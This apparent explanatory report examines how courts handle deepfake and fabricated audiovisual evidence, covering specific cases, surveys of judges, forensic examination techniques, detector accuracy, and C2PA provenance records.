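The same metadata describes an ordinary camera recording of Haas, but the pictures show a synthetic speaker. Either the metadata is false or the phone was pointed at something other than Haas, and both possibilities contradict the account that came with the exhibit. Neither shows whether Haas, Mendones or someone else made the video. The case against the plaintiffs is that they offered the videos and failed to explain them.

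EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, likens the reasoning in *Mendones* to that in *Rossbach*, a 2021 case in New York. In *Rossbach*, a woman said that harassing messages had arrived on her old iPhone, but the picture of them contained an emoji in a design that the phone could not display. That argument was much better, because the impossible feature was in the item itself. The dates of Apple's software in *Mendones* show only that one of many methods of forgery was unavailable.

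### A false recording behind an indictment

In *United States v. Hernandez*, a Texas case, an informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after giving the government false audiovisual evidence. Before anyone noticed it was false, prosecutors had used it to obtain an indictment of an innocent person in an earlier case. *Hernandez* appears in the May 2026 agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that proposes changes to the federal rules. The papers include a memo from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

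The prosecution later moved to dismiss the earlier case without giving a reason. The records of that case contain no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The details came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant in January 2026. The memo does not identify generative AI as the source. An informant could also fake a recording with an accomplice's voice or ordinary editing software, so *Hernandez* is evidence about false recordings in general.

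The innocent person had the strongest reason to object but no chance to do so in time. A federal grand jury, which decides whether to indict, hears only from the prosecution, which needs to show only probable cause. Rule 901 does not apply there. An informant can supply both the recording and the testimony that it is genuine, so only the prosecutor is in a position to doubt it. Accepting an informant's own recording at that stage fails the test set out in the first section.

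Preventing informants from submitting fake recordings is mostly a matter of police practice. If agents provide the recorder, watch the informant go into the meeting and collect the recorder when it ends, the informant would have to stage a live conversation with an impostor to fake the recording. Agents can also check the recording against phone company records that the informant doesn't control. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether the file looks AI-generated.

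### Genuine recordings called fake

The opposite problem is the deepfake defence, in which someone confronted with a damaging item claims that AI made it. If the claim is false but succeeds, the benefit to the liar is called the liar's dividend.

Hazlett says that Canada has seen few deepfake cases, and that those she knows of have typically been criminal cases involving this defence. One is *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario trial described in CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026). The charges included impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer, and assaulting an officer causing bodily harm. The accused encountered an officer who was carrying out a traffic stop of a motorist. The officer's body camera and car camera recorded the whole encounter, and at trial the accused questioned whether the recordings were authentic.

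Footage from two cameras is much harder for an outsider to forge, because every movement has to match from both angles. It is weaker evidence against a claim that the police themselves faked it, since they hold both recordings. The motorist in the traffic stop or a hospital's record of the injury would be a better source for answering that claim.

Canadian law makes it fairly easy to get past the first objection. As of June 2026, Canada had no single set of rules on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026), so courts rely on existing statutes such as the Canada Evidence Act. Kelly Friedman, a litigator whom Mach interviewed, complains that the Act presumes an electronic record to be authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly. Strictly, that presumption concerns integrity, and the party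 offering the record must still produce some evidence that it is what it purports to be, though the bar is as low as the American one. Friedman is right about the practical effect, because a phone that is working properly will store a deepfake as accurately as a genuine recording.

Some deepfake defences can be tested easily by questioning the person in the recording under oath, since that person is often the easiest to ask. In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who died in a Tesla while using Autopilot, wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes and would not confirm that the recordings were genuine. Judge Evette Pennypacker, in Santa Clara County, called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Someone who denies a recording under oath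 takes a risk that a lawyer making a general remark about deepfakes does not.

American courts also limit what lawyers may suggest to a jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The trial judge refused to allow this, and a federal appeals court agreed, saying the defence was "throwing the veracity of text message screenshots writ large into doubt" without connecting the point to Peterson's case.

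The defence has a point. As the arithmetic in the first section shows, a recording proves less when it is easy to forge, so a juror who thinks forgery is difficult will give the screenshot too much weight. But the demonstration applies equally to every screenshot in every trial. To decide about this one, jurors need to know whether anyone had the motive and opportunity to fake it. If a defendant can point to a former partner who had the phone for a week, the demonstration becomes useful and a judge ought to allow it.

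In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a 2021 New York case, defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The jury found for the defendant, and the court threw out the judgment. The ruling protects plaintiffs with genuine videos, but it came after a whole trial and required another one.

### Experiments on doubt

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some also saw an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. These false denials raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, and worked better than staying silent or apologising. They had little effect when participants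 had seen the scandal on video.

This seems like good news for courts, where recordings matter most, but the surveys predate the video generators of the last two years, and trust in video may have fallen since. Jurors also differ from survey participants because they hear the other side's answer and must discuss the evidence together before they decide.

For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fabricated video of Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to be uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less.

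A criminal defendant needs only a reasonable doubt, so a juror who thinks nobody can tell any more whether an item is genuine is as useful as one who believes the defence. In a civil case, that uncertainty helps only if it tips the balance of probabilities. Neither experiment involved a jury, and neither is an estimate of how many guilty defendants go free.

### How much a challenger should have to show

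A court could reduce false objections by asking the objector for some evidence first, as an Iowa court did in *Amyda*. In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center asked federal judges whether they would do the same. Of the 905 who had never faced a deepfake challenge and answered the question, 745 (82%) would require some initial showing before inquiring further. Most of them described the showing they would require, and the researchers classified these 679 answers by the minimum each judge would accept.

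| Least the judge would accept | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit | 283 | 42% |
| An argument with a reason behind it | 240 | 35% |
| It depends on the case | 41 | 6% |
| Unsure | 36 | 5% |
| More information from the proponent instead | 26 | 4% |
| Expert evidence | 22 | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 17 | 3% |
| Other | 14 | 2% |

Some judges also described what the objection should be about. In 89 answers, they wanted a direct attack on the item, such as a visible "tell" in the video. In 53, they mentioned an indirect attack, such as that the video shows a person somewhere they have never been.

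The judges who had faced a challenge answered differently. Eight had required an initial showing and nine had not (two of these 17 had skipped the question about whether they had ever faced a challenge). Two of the eight had required expert evidence. These numbers are very small, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a judge who imagines a challenge may picture a lawyer who just says "deepfake", whereas a real objection probably comes with a reason.

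Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that an objection that merely calls an item a deepfake will fail in most federal courtrooms. That seems right, but an objector doesn't necessarily need a technical report, since three quarters of the judges who described the showing they would require would accept an affidavit or a decent argument.

An example with invented numbers suggests that these judges are asking for about the right amount. Suppose 1,000 people face a damaging recording, and 20 of the recordings are fake. All 20 victims object, and so do 300 of the other 980, because objecting is free and might help. Each objection the judge takes up leads to a $5,000 examination.

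| What the judge requires first | Victims who get an examination, out of 20 | Others who get one, out of 300 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 300 | $1,600,000 |
| A sworn denial and a specific reason | 18 | 60 | $390,000 |
| An expert's report | 5 | 10 | $75,000 |

Requiring a sworn denial and a reason saves $1.21 million and turns away two victims, a saving of about $605,000 per victim turned away. Also requiring an expert's report saves another $315,000 but turns away 13 more, or only about $24,000 per victim. Most victims of a fake can swear to what they know, but few can pay an expert before the court has agreed there is anything to examine.

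The numbers would look worse if victims often could not give a specific reason. This happens when the forger was careful, or when the person in the video was asleep or drunk and cannot say what happened. Sworn denials are also a problem in criminal trials, because defendants have a right to silence. A judge could instead accept a sworn statement from someone else who knows the facts, or let the defence lawyer give a reason and say how to check it.

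The Center also asked whether the committee should amend the rules on authenticity. The committee has a draft Rule 901(c) ready if it decides to do so. Of the 889 judges without experience of a challenge, 487 (55%) said yes, compared with 5 of the 15 with experience. This difference does not establish that experienced judges find the existing rules good enough. If they held the same opinions as the other judges, a group of 15 would still include five or fewer supporters about 8% of the time.

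### Why the survey cannot count fakes

The Center surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialised courts, and 931 (45%) responded. Asked whether any litigant in their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake, 15 said yes and 914 said no.

Ten of the fifteen had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Of the 13 district and magistrate judges among them, nine had seen challenges only in civil cases. This differs from Hazlett's impression of Canada, perhaps because civil litigants who object to an item are often complaining about one that really is fake, rather than using the deepfake defence.

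The researchers could trace only four of the cases. In one, a dispute involving a law firm, the expert report supporting the challenge came too late, so the judge never decided whether the video was genuine. The second concerned a party's use of a zoomed-in clip. The third was *Hernandez*, and in the fourth the court file showed no dispute about evidence. Two other judges said a concern had come up but never needed a ruling. None of the four traceable cases gives other judges a decision on the merits to follow.

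The Center asked about objections, not fakes, so "2% of judges" is weak evidence that fakes are rare. Twenty-six challenges would be consistent with 26 fakes that were all caught, with 2,600 fakes of which 1% were caught, or with no fakes, if every objection was to a genuine item. Hazlett warns that the shortage of reported cases should not give "false comfort", because a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects.

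The survey also asked about challenges by litigants, so a federal judge who raised the problem herself, as Judge Kolakowski did in *Mendones*, could truthfully have answered that there were none. Fakes that lead to a guilty plea or a quick settlement may never reach a judge. And the survey covered only federal courts, while most American family cases, evictions and small debt claims go through state courts, where many people have no lawyer to object for them.

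A random audit of recordings that courts have already admitted would be dull and fairly expensive, but it would replace a guess about the rate of fakes with a measured estimate. Researchers could draw 500 of these recordings at random and trace each one back to the device or the company that stored it. If all 500 turned out to be genuine, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of fakes was below about 0.6%. Careful researchers would report untraceable recordings separately instead of counting them as genuine.

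### When the state must prove the fake

A defendant who calls a recording fake needs only to raise a doubt, but prosecutors who charge someone with making a deepfake must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the item is one. New Hampshire brought its first such case against Jaxen Cole. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, the state accused him of posting a police officer's body-camera video in which someone had digitally changed the officer's words. He faced two felony charges under a law that took effect in January 2025.

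A jury found an internet personality not guilty of felony deepfake charges in September 2026 (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*). Sandle (2026) writes in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* that the verdict shows how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated when synthetic media looks almost real.

That explanation does not fit the law very well. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as media in which someone has "digitally altered" a person's face, body or voice so that the person appears, for instance, to say something they never said. The prosecution does not have to prove that AI was used. The police also had the original footage, and playing the two versions one after the other is an excellent test for alteration.

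Other parts of the offence look harder to prove. The state had to show that Cole acted knowingly and with a purpose such as embarrassing or harassing the officer, and the law exempts satire and parody. Before the trial, his lawyer said the video was protected satire. The verdict may reflect any of these points, since juries do not give reasons. Whether AI was used would matter directly under a separate exemption, for media that depends substantially on a human impersonator working without AI. If a defendant claimed that a friend had imitated the officer's voice, prosecutors might have to disprove it.

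Courts can therefore learn little from the acquittal about detecting deepfakes. A prosecution over an entirely invented scene would be a better test, because there would be no original to compare it with. Prosecutors would need evidence such as the AI company's record of who requested the video, or the working files on the maker's computer.

One clause of the New Hampshire law is relevant to cases like *Hernandez*. If a deepfake leads to someone's arrest, the maker commits a separate felony and must pay that person's defence costs, or repay the state if it provided the lawyer. This shifts the expense of a successful challenge to the person who caused it. It helps only if investigators find the forger and the forger can pay, and an innocent person still has to get through the months before that happens.

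### An openly synthetic video

In *State v. Horcasitas*, nobody needed to prove or deny that AI had made the video shown at sentencing. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting and killing Christopher Pelkey during a 2021 road rage confrontation in Arizona. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played the video, which showed an AI likeness of her brother speaking words she had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness first explained that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", then spoke of forgiveness.

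The judge said he loved the video and imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The state and the victims had argued that the video was clearly credited to the sister and no different from other videos families show at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

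The court disagreed, and compared the video with photographs from an earlier case that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The photographs had come close to prejudicing the judge, but they recorded a real moment, whereas the AI video "does not reflect actual events", the court wrote (quoted in Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*).

The video was authentic, since it was exactly what Wales said it was. Although she was open about its origin, it still affected the judge, who felt it "was genuine" and spoke of the victim's "obvious forgiveness". Wales may well have known what her brother would have wanted to say, but the forgiveness in the script was her account of his feelings, and the judge seems to have credited it to Pelkey. A label at the start of a video can prevent deception about how it was made and still leave viewers confused about whose words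 they are hearing.

Wales told Gault that the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, and that no jury ever saw it. If the ruling stands, the same judge will resentence Horcasitas, and Wales plans to deliver the same words herself, without the video. That would at least make it clear who is speaking, but the judge has already seen the video and may remember it.

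## Examining a file for signs of fabrication

The judge in *Horcasitas* knew from the start that software had made the video. But when the parties disagree about where a recording came from, one of them can hire a forensic examiner to look for the traces that cameras, editing programs and AI generators leave in files. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example denies kicking the landlord's door and says the video is a deepfake. The landlord's brother says he filmed it on his phone and sent it through a messaging app. The tenant's examiner would probably examine the phone first, then the file and the picture, and finally records that neither side controls.

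### The steps of an examination

The examiner first needs the native file, the file exactly as the camera app saved it. She copies the phone's storage, computes a hash of the copy and looks for the clip. Judges often required the negatives when photographs were new as evidence, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025). A phone can provide more information than a negative, because its photo library usually records when each item arrived and often which app added it. If a web browser added the clip, the brother's story becomes doubtful. But this step requires the phone, which the police in *Amyda* never found. If only the copy sent through the app survives, the examiner can't do this step or parts of most of the later ones.

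She then reads the metadata and, because people can easily change metadata, examines the structure of the file. A video file consists of labelled blocks that hold the picture, sound and timing, and each phone model or editing program arranges them differently. The examiner records a test clip on the same phone model and software and compares the two files. That comparison would have tested the iPhone 6 Plus label in *Mendones* much better than the release date of Apple's AI features did. But messaging apps often rebuild a video in their own format, so a genuine clip and a generated one can end up with the same structure, and the examiner can then tell only which app handled the file last.

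Compression can also reveal editing. Cameras save space by dividing each frame into small squares and discarding fine detail within each one. Editing the picture and saving it again compresses it a second time, which leaves a statistical pattern on top of the first, and a pasted-in face may have a different compression history from the wall behind it. Tests for these patterns work best on a file that nobody has compressed again since the edit. They can expose changes to part of a genuine clip, but they are much less useful against a wholly generated one, which has the same compression history throughout. Sending either kind of clip through an app compresses it again and may hide the earlier pattern.

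If the examiner has the camera, she can compare the clip with the camera's sensor noise. Each pixel on a sensor responds to light slightly more or less strongly than it should, and this error stays much the same from one picture to the next:

recorded brightness ≈ true brightness × (1 + *k*) + random noise

Here *k* is the pixel's fixed error, often around 1% or less. The examiner photographs an evenly lit wall 50 times and averages the results, which reduces the random noise by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50) but leaves *k* unchanged. She then checks whether the same pattern of errors appears in the disputed clip.

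Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) tested this method on more than a million photographs from 6,896 cameras in *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*. It missed about 2.4% of true matches and had a false match rate of about 2 in 100,000. Today's phones are harder to match because they merge several exposures into one photograph and shift video frames to steady them, so the pixels no longer line up. Shrinking and compressing a clip also weakens the pattern. A generated clip should not match the brother's camera, but a genuine clip that has been through an app may not match either. A match shows that the camera recorded the file, though someone may have pointed it at a screen.

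Light, sound and timing survive re-sharing better than fine detail does. An app that discards fine detail, for example, does not move the shadows. In a photograph with one main light, lines drawn from points on a shadow through the matching points on the object should all meet at the light. In a video, a speaker's lips should close for the sounds *m*, *b* and *p*. The examiner needs clear shadows or a visible mouth for these checks, but does not need the phone or the native file. An impossible shadow is strong evidence of fabrication, but correct shadows are only weak evidence that a clip is genuine, and that evidence gets weaker as generators improve.

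The hum of mains electricity in a recording can sometimes show when it was made. The hum has a frequency of 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country, which drifts slightly as supply and demand change. The drift is the same across a grid, so an examiner can match the hum on a recording against a log of the grid. By 2012 London's Metropolitan Police had been recording the British hum continuously for seven years for this purpose. The method needs a log for the right grid and date, and usually several minutes of sound with the hum still in it, which voice compression may remove. Where it works, it is strong evidence, because a generator would not normally reproduce the grid's drift at a particular date and time.

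The last step is to compare the clip with outside facts. The examiner or the tenant's lawyer can check whether a neighbour's doorbell camera filmed the tenant arriving, whether his phone was near the building, and when a locksmith repaired the door. Re-sharing the clip or using a better generator does not change these records. But they are available only if someone kept them, and they may not reveal a small edit, such as one changed sentence.

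Hany Farid, a professor whose own detection tools now miss some deepfakes, has suggested another outside source, GovTech reported. AI companies could store a fingerprint of each image they generate, and a court could then ask them whether an image is one of theirs. An ordinary hash would not be enough, because it changes when an app compresses the image, so the companies would need a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. A match would be strong evidence that a company's model generated the image. The lack of a match would prove very little, because the check would miss images from models that people run on their own computers.

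Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal evidence committee, has listed eight facts that might support a claim of fabrication. They include odd metadata, a missing native file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, counts at most two that a person could see or hear in the recording itself.

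### Automated detectors

An automated detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of items labelled genuine or fake. It scores each new item, and the user chooses the score above which to call an item fake. This is far cheaper than a full examination and needs no phone or native file. But the detector learns patterns typical of the generators that produced its training fakes, and it may do badly on fakes from other generators.

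Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested leading open-source detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. The AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older academic datasets. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so a fall of that size takes even an almost perfect detector close to guessing.

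Commercial detectors and open models that the researchers retrained on part of the new collection did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Retraining helps because it exposes the detector to current fakes, so users need to know when the vendor last updated it. Le and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization and Benchmarking of Deepfake Detectors in a Unified Framework*, tested 16 leading detectors and found none reliable on real-world deepfakes. One trained on celebrities' faces did much worse on other people, which would include most tenants.

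Compression makes altered video harder to detect. In *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler and colleagues altered faces in 1,000 online videos by four methods. Their best detector was right about 99% of the time on uncompressed video, 96% after light compression and 81% after heavy compression. Those fakes are now old, and newer detectors are trained on compressed video to limit the loss of accuracy. But compression still discards the fine detail that contains many of the traces of alteration.

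Forgers can use detectors too. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, describes generation and detection as a cat-and-mouse game in which adversaries keep changing their methods to evade detection. A detector's published accuracy therefore measures its performance on past fakes, most of which were not designed to evade it.

### What a flag means when fakes are rare

Suppose a court runs a detector on 1,000 exhibits, of which 10 are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine exhibits. It therefore flags 9 fakes and 99 genuine exhibits, so only about 8% of the 108 flagged exhibits are fake. Many people would expect 90%. Honest litigants would have to defend the 99 genuine exhibits.

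A flag from the detector multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 9 (the likelihood ratio), because the detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine items. Fakes are so rare here that the odds remain low even after a flag. The result is different if the court tests only items that someone has challenged with a reason. In the invented figures of the previous section, 18 victims of fakes and 60 other people made a sworn denial and gave a specific reason.

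| Items tested | Fake | Genuine | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Chance that a flagged item is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every exhibit | 10 | 990 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Only those challenged on oath, with a reason | 18 | 60 | 16 | 6 | 73% |
| The same challenged items, heavily compressed | 18 | 60 | 11 | 18 | 38% |

The last row shows the result if compression weakens the detector so that it catches only 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 30% of genuine items. A flag then raises the chance of a fake only from 23% to 38%, which hardly justifies a dispute over it in court.

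A second detector helps less than it seems to. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, an exhibit flagged by both in the screening of all 1,000 would have a 45% chance of being fake. But two programs trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same dim, blurry doorbell clips. A witness who reports a flag should say how much more often the tool flags fakes than genuine items of the same kind, and let the jury, which has heard the rest of the evidence, judge how likely this item is to be fake.

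### How well people do

Jurors without detection software have to rely on their eyes and ears. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time on average, and the margin of error (48.9% to 62.1%) included the 50% expected from guessing. They did somewhat better on audio (62%) and video (57%) than on images (53%). Most of these experiments used generators that are now out of date, so jurors today may well do worse. In *FaceForensics++*, compression reduced the accuracy of both people and software, and people's accuracy fell from 69% on uncompressed video to 59% on heavily compressed video.

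Rule 901(b)(5) lets a witness authenticate a recording by recognising the speaker's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners real and cloned voices. Listeners took a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time and correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Farid called the rule "insane" in an interview with the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026), and said that people he spoke to at the Department of Justice doubted it needed to change.

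The experiment does not quite match the courtroom, because its listeners were strangers to the speakers. A wife who has heard her husband's voice for twenty years might notice a clone that they missed. Her familiarity is still not a strong safeguard, since she would usually hear a short, compressed clip, perhaps after someone had told her whose voice it was. The detective in the earlier example, who interviewed the suspect for twenty minutes, is much more like the study's listeners.

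Experts don't stay good at spotting fakes by eye for long either. Farid has begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* profile. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said, though he remained confident in his slower analysis.

### The October 2026 panel

The federal evidence committee opened its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific method to detect them. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that media from recent models now takes little time or money to make and that people cannot tell it apart from authentic material. Brinsa, who reports both statements, notes that most coverage focused on the companies'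 warning.

The other panellists included people who work on detection, among them Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University and James Horan of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Farid is much more hopeful. He had told Nixon Peabody in August that, with a little time, his team "can almost always get to the bottom of it", using tests of geometry, physics, statistics and biometrics. He thinks courts, unlike social media users, have that time. Subrahmanian has presented research to judges on his university's Global Online Deepfake Detection System, according to a brief from Northwestern Buffett, the university's institute for global affairs. The system uses human analysts as well as algorithms.

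Anderson and Farid disagree less than they appear to. Anderson was making a prediction about images, and it is plausible that generators will eventually leave no trace in the pixels that survives being sent through a messaging app. Farid was describing what his team can do now in a particular case. A good examiner also has the phone and the outside records, and a perfect image would not change those. If Anderson is right, the early steps of an examination will gradually stop working, but the last step will still work.

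Both have an interest in the answer. Anderson's work at OpenAI covers provenance, the signed records and watermarks that companies offer as an alternative to detection, while Farid co-founded GetReal Security, which sells detection. Farid's "almost always" is also hard to check, because in a real dispute there is often nobody who can later confirm whether the examiner was right. To find out, examiners could be tested blind, with clips of known origin mixed into their ordinary work. NIST would be a natural organiser because it already runs public evaluations of systems that generate and detect synthetic content.

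The committee has heard confident claims about detection before. In 2024 Capra relied on Grant Fredericks, the president of a forensic video company, who argued that courts would catch fakes because examiners had advanced tools and because the person offering a fake could not answer basic questions, such as who made the video, when, and with what technology. e-Discovery Team's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (2024) objected that the company did not claim on its website to have any new detection technology. The questions have held up better than the tools, but they help only when courts insist on answers. In *Amyda*, the prosecution could not answer them, and the jury saw the video anyway.

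Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, thinks courts can insist on answers without new rules. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) reports that she points to faked double-exposure photographs, which courts were dealing with as early as the 1860s. Lawyers can already attack an item's provenance, chain of custody or digital integrity, and judges can refuse to let a witness who wasn't at the scene authenticate a video. Her argument is persuasive for parties with lawyers, but it assumes that the other side knows what to ask for, and a tenant without a lawyer is unlikely to demand a native file.

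### Getting the examiner's opinion admitted

Once the tenant has an examiner's report, he needs the judge to let the jury hear it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges assessing reliability consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether other specialists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

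The landlord's video has to meet only the sufficiency standard, which is easier to satisfy than the standard for the expert who calls the video fake. The standards differ because jurors can judge whether a brother is lying more easily than whether a statistical method is sound. As a result, though, courts will sometimes admit doubtful recordings and exclude the best evidence against them.

Sensor noise analysis should do well under *Daubert* when the examiner has the camera and a good file, because researchers have published error rates from large tests. An automated detector is harder to defend because its vendor may have measured an error rate on laboratory fakes but not on clips sent through a messaging app. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has suggested that courts ask whether an AI system "was used in the domain where it has proven to perform accurately".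 The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules treat this as part of the existing *Daubert* requirement that a method fit the case. A detector tested on celebrities' faces would be a poor fit for the landlord's video.

Vendors may also refuse to explain how their detectors work. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, argue that trade secrets seldom justify keeping the other side from examining an AI tool, and that judges should order disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the information. That seems right, because only the party using the secret method could have chosen a different one.

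AI can also add false details during the examination itself. Farid told Nixon Peabody that investigators have begun using AI "enhancement" on grainy pictures of faces and number plates, and that the software invents details to make the picture crisp. In *Washington v. Puloka*, a 2024 murder case, the defence wanted to show jurors a phone video that its expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The judge excluded the sharpened video because Washington's state courts apply an older test that requires general acceptance, and forensic video analysts did not accept the software for this use. The original phone video was still available, so the ruling withheld only detail that the camera may never have recorded.

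### What an examination costs

According to *The End of Reality* (2025) by NAPCO, an association of court administrators, a party who needs only some hourly advice from a digital forensics specialist may pay a few hundred dollars, while a full project can cost several thousand and a high-profile case much more. Testimony usually costs extra. The $12,000 claim in the earlier example was just too small to justify an examination, and most small claims are worth far less. If the landlord wants $2,000 for the door and an examiner has an even chance of proving the video fake, a $3,000 project isn't worth it for the tenant, who would break even only if the claim were $6,000.

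In federal criminal cases, a judge can authorise public money for an expert when a defendant needs one for an adequate defence and cannot afford one. Rule 706 also lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, but in most civil cases the judge divides the fee between the parties, so the tenant might still have to pay half. A court that hears hundreds of small claims could do better by keeping one examiner on retainer to spend perhaps an hour on each case, looking at the file and telling the judge which records to ask for.

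Even the tenant can afford an hour of advice, and he should get it early because the neighbour's doorbell camera may record over its footage within weeks. The file the landlord sent him will be just as easy to examine next year.

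## Checking a file's provenance record

An examiner works backwards from a finished file to its source, but a signing camera records the source when it takes the picture. It protects this record with a digital signature, so anyone with the right software can check it later without the camera or an expert.

The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to C2PA's news page, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024. The records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

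### From the camera to the validator

Suppose the landlord photographs his broken door with a phone that supports the standard. The steps below follow C2PA (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification. (Version 2.4 came out in April.)

The phone first creates assertions, which are statements about the picture. They can include the phone's model, the time, the location and a thumbnail. One assertion must contain a hash of the picture, which binds the record to the file.

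The phone then writes the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a secret key. The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certification authority certifies that the key belongs to a particular product. The signer is the phone or its software, and the core standard does not cover who was holding the phone.

As an optional next step, the phone sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the date and time and signs the result. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which the phone embeds in the picture file.

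The landlord now opens the photograph in an editing program that supports the standard, crops out a neighbour's car and brightens the door. The old hash no longer matches the file, so the program writes a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and its own signature. The list may be incomplete, although the specification recommends that the program state whether it is complete. The new manifest also names the first photograph as an ingredient, meaning a source file, and includes a copy of the phone's manifest.

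The tenant loads the edited picture into a validator, a program or website that checks these records.

| What the validator checks | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The signature against the claim | Nobody has changed the claim since someone signed it with that key | Whether someone tricked the device into signing |
| The assertions against the hashes in the claim | The assertions are the ones the key signed | Whether they are true |
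| The hash against the picture | The parts of the file that the hash covers have not changed since the last signature | The parts it does not cover |
| The certificate against the trust list | An approved authority issued the certificate | How carefully anyone tested the product |
| Revocation, if the validator looks | The authority had not withdrawn the certificate | Whether someone has misused the key without the authority knowing |
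| The time-stamp, if there is one | The signature existed by that time | When someone took the picture |
| The results for the ingredient | The editing program found the original valid when it opened it | What the original looked like |

The last row matters because the edited file usually doesn't contain the original picture, so the validator cannot repeat the editing program's check, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. The tenant therefore depends on the program's result for the first half of the photograph's history. If he gets the original from the landlord, he can run the check himself.

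Anyone checking a provenance record should also look at where it starts. An editing program can sign a picture that arrived with no record, and the validator then reports an ingredient of unknown provenance. The record of later edits, such as cropping, can be valid even though the picture's origin is unknown.

### Valid and trusted

A validator can report a manifest as "valid" but not "trusted". "Valid" means that the manifest is intact and correctly signed, but anyone can create a certificate and sign with it. "Trusted" means that the validator can also trace the certificate to an authority on a list it accepts. The coalition maintains one list for signers and another for time-stamping services, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, and users can add others. A printout offered in court should therefore show whether the manifest was trusted or only valid, and which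 list the validator used.

To get on the coalition's list, a manufacturer goes through its conformance programme, which had a soft launch in June 2025, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. C2PA says publicly that products in the programme meet "stringent technical and security requirements". But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarises a talk on the plans, explains that manufacturers would at first certify themselves, because audits would be complex and delay the launch.

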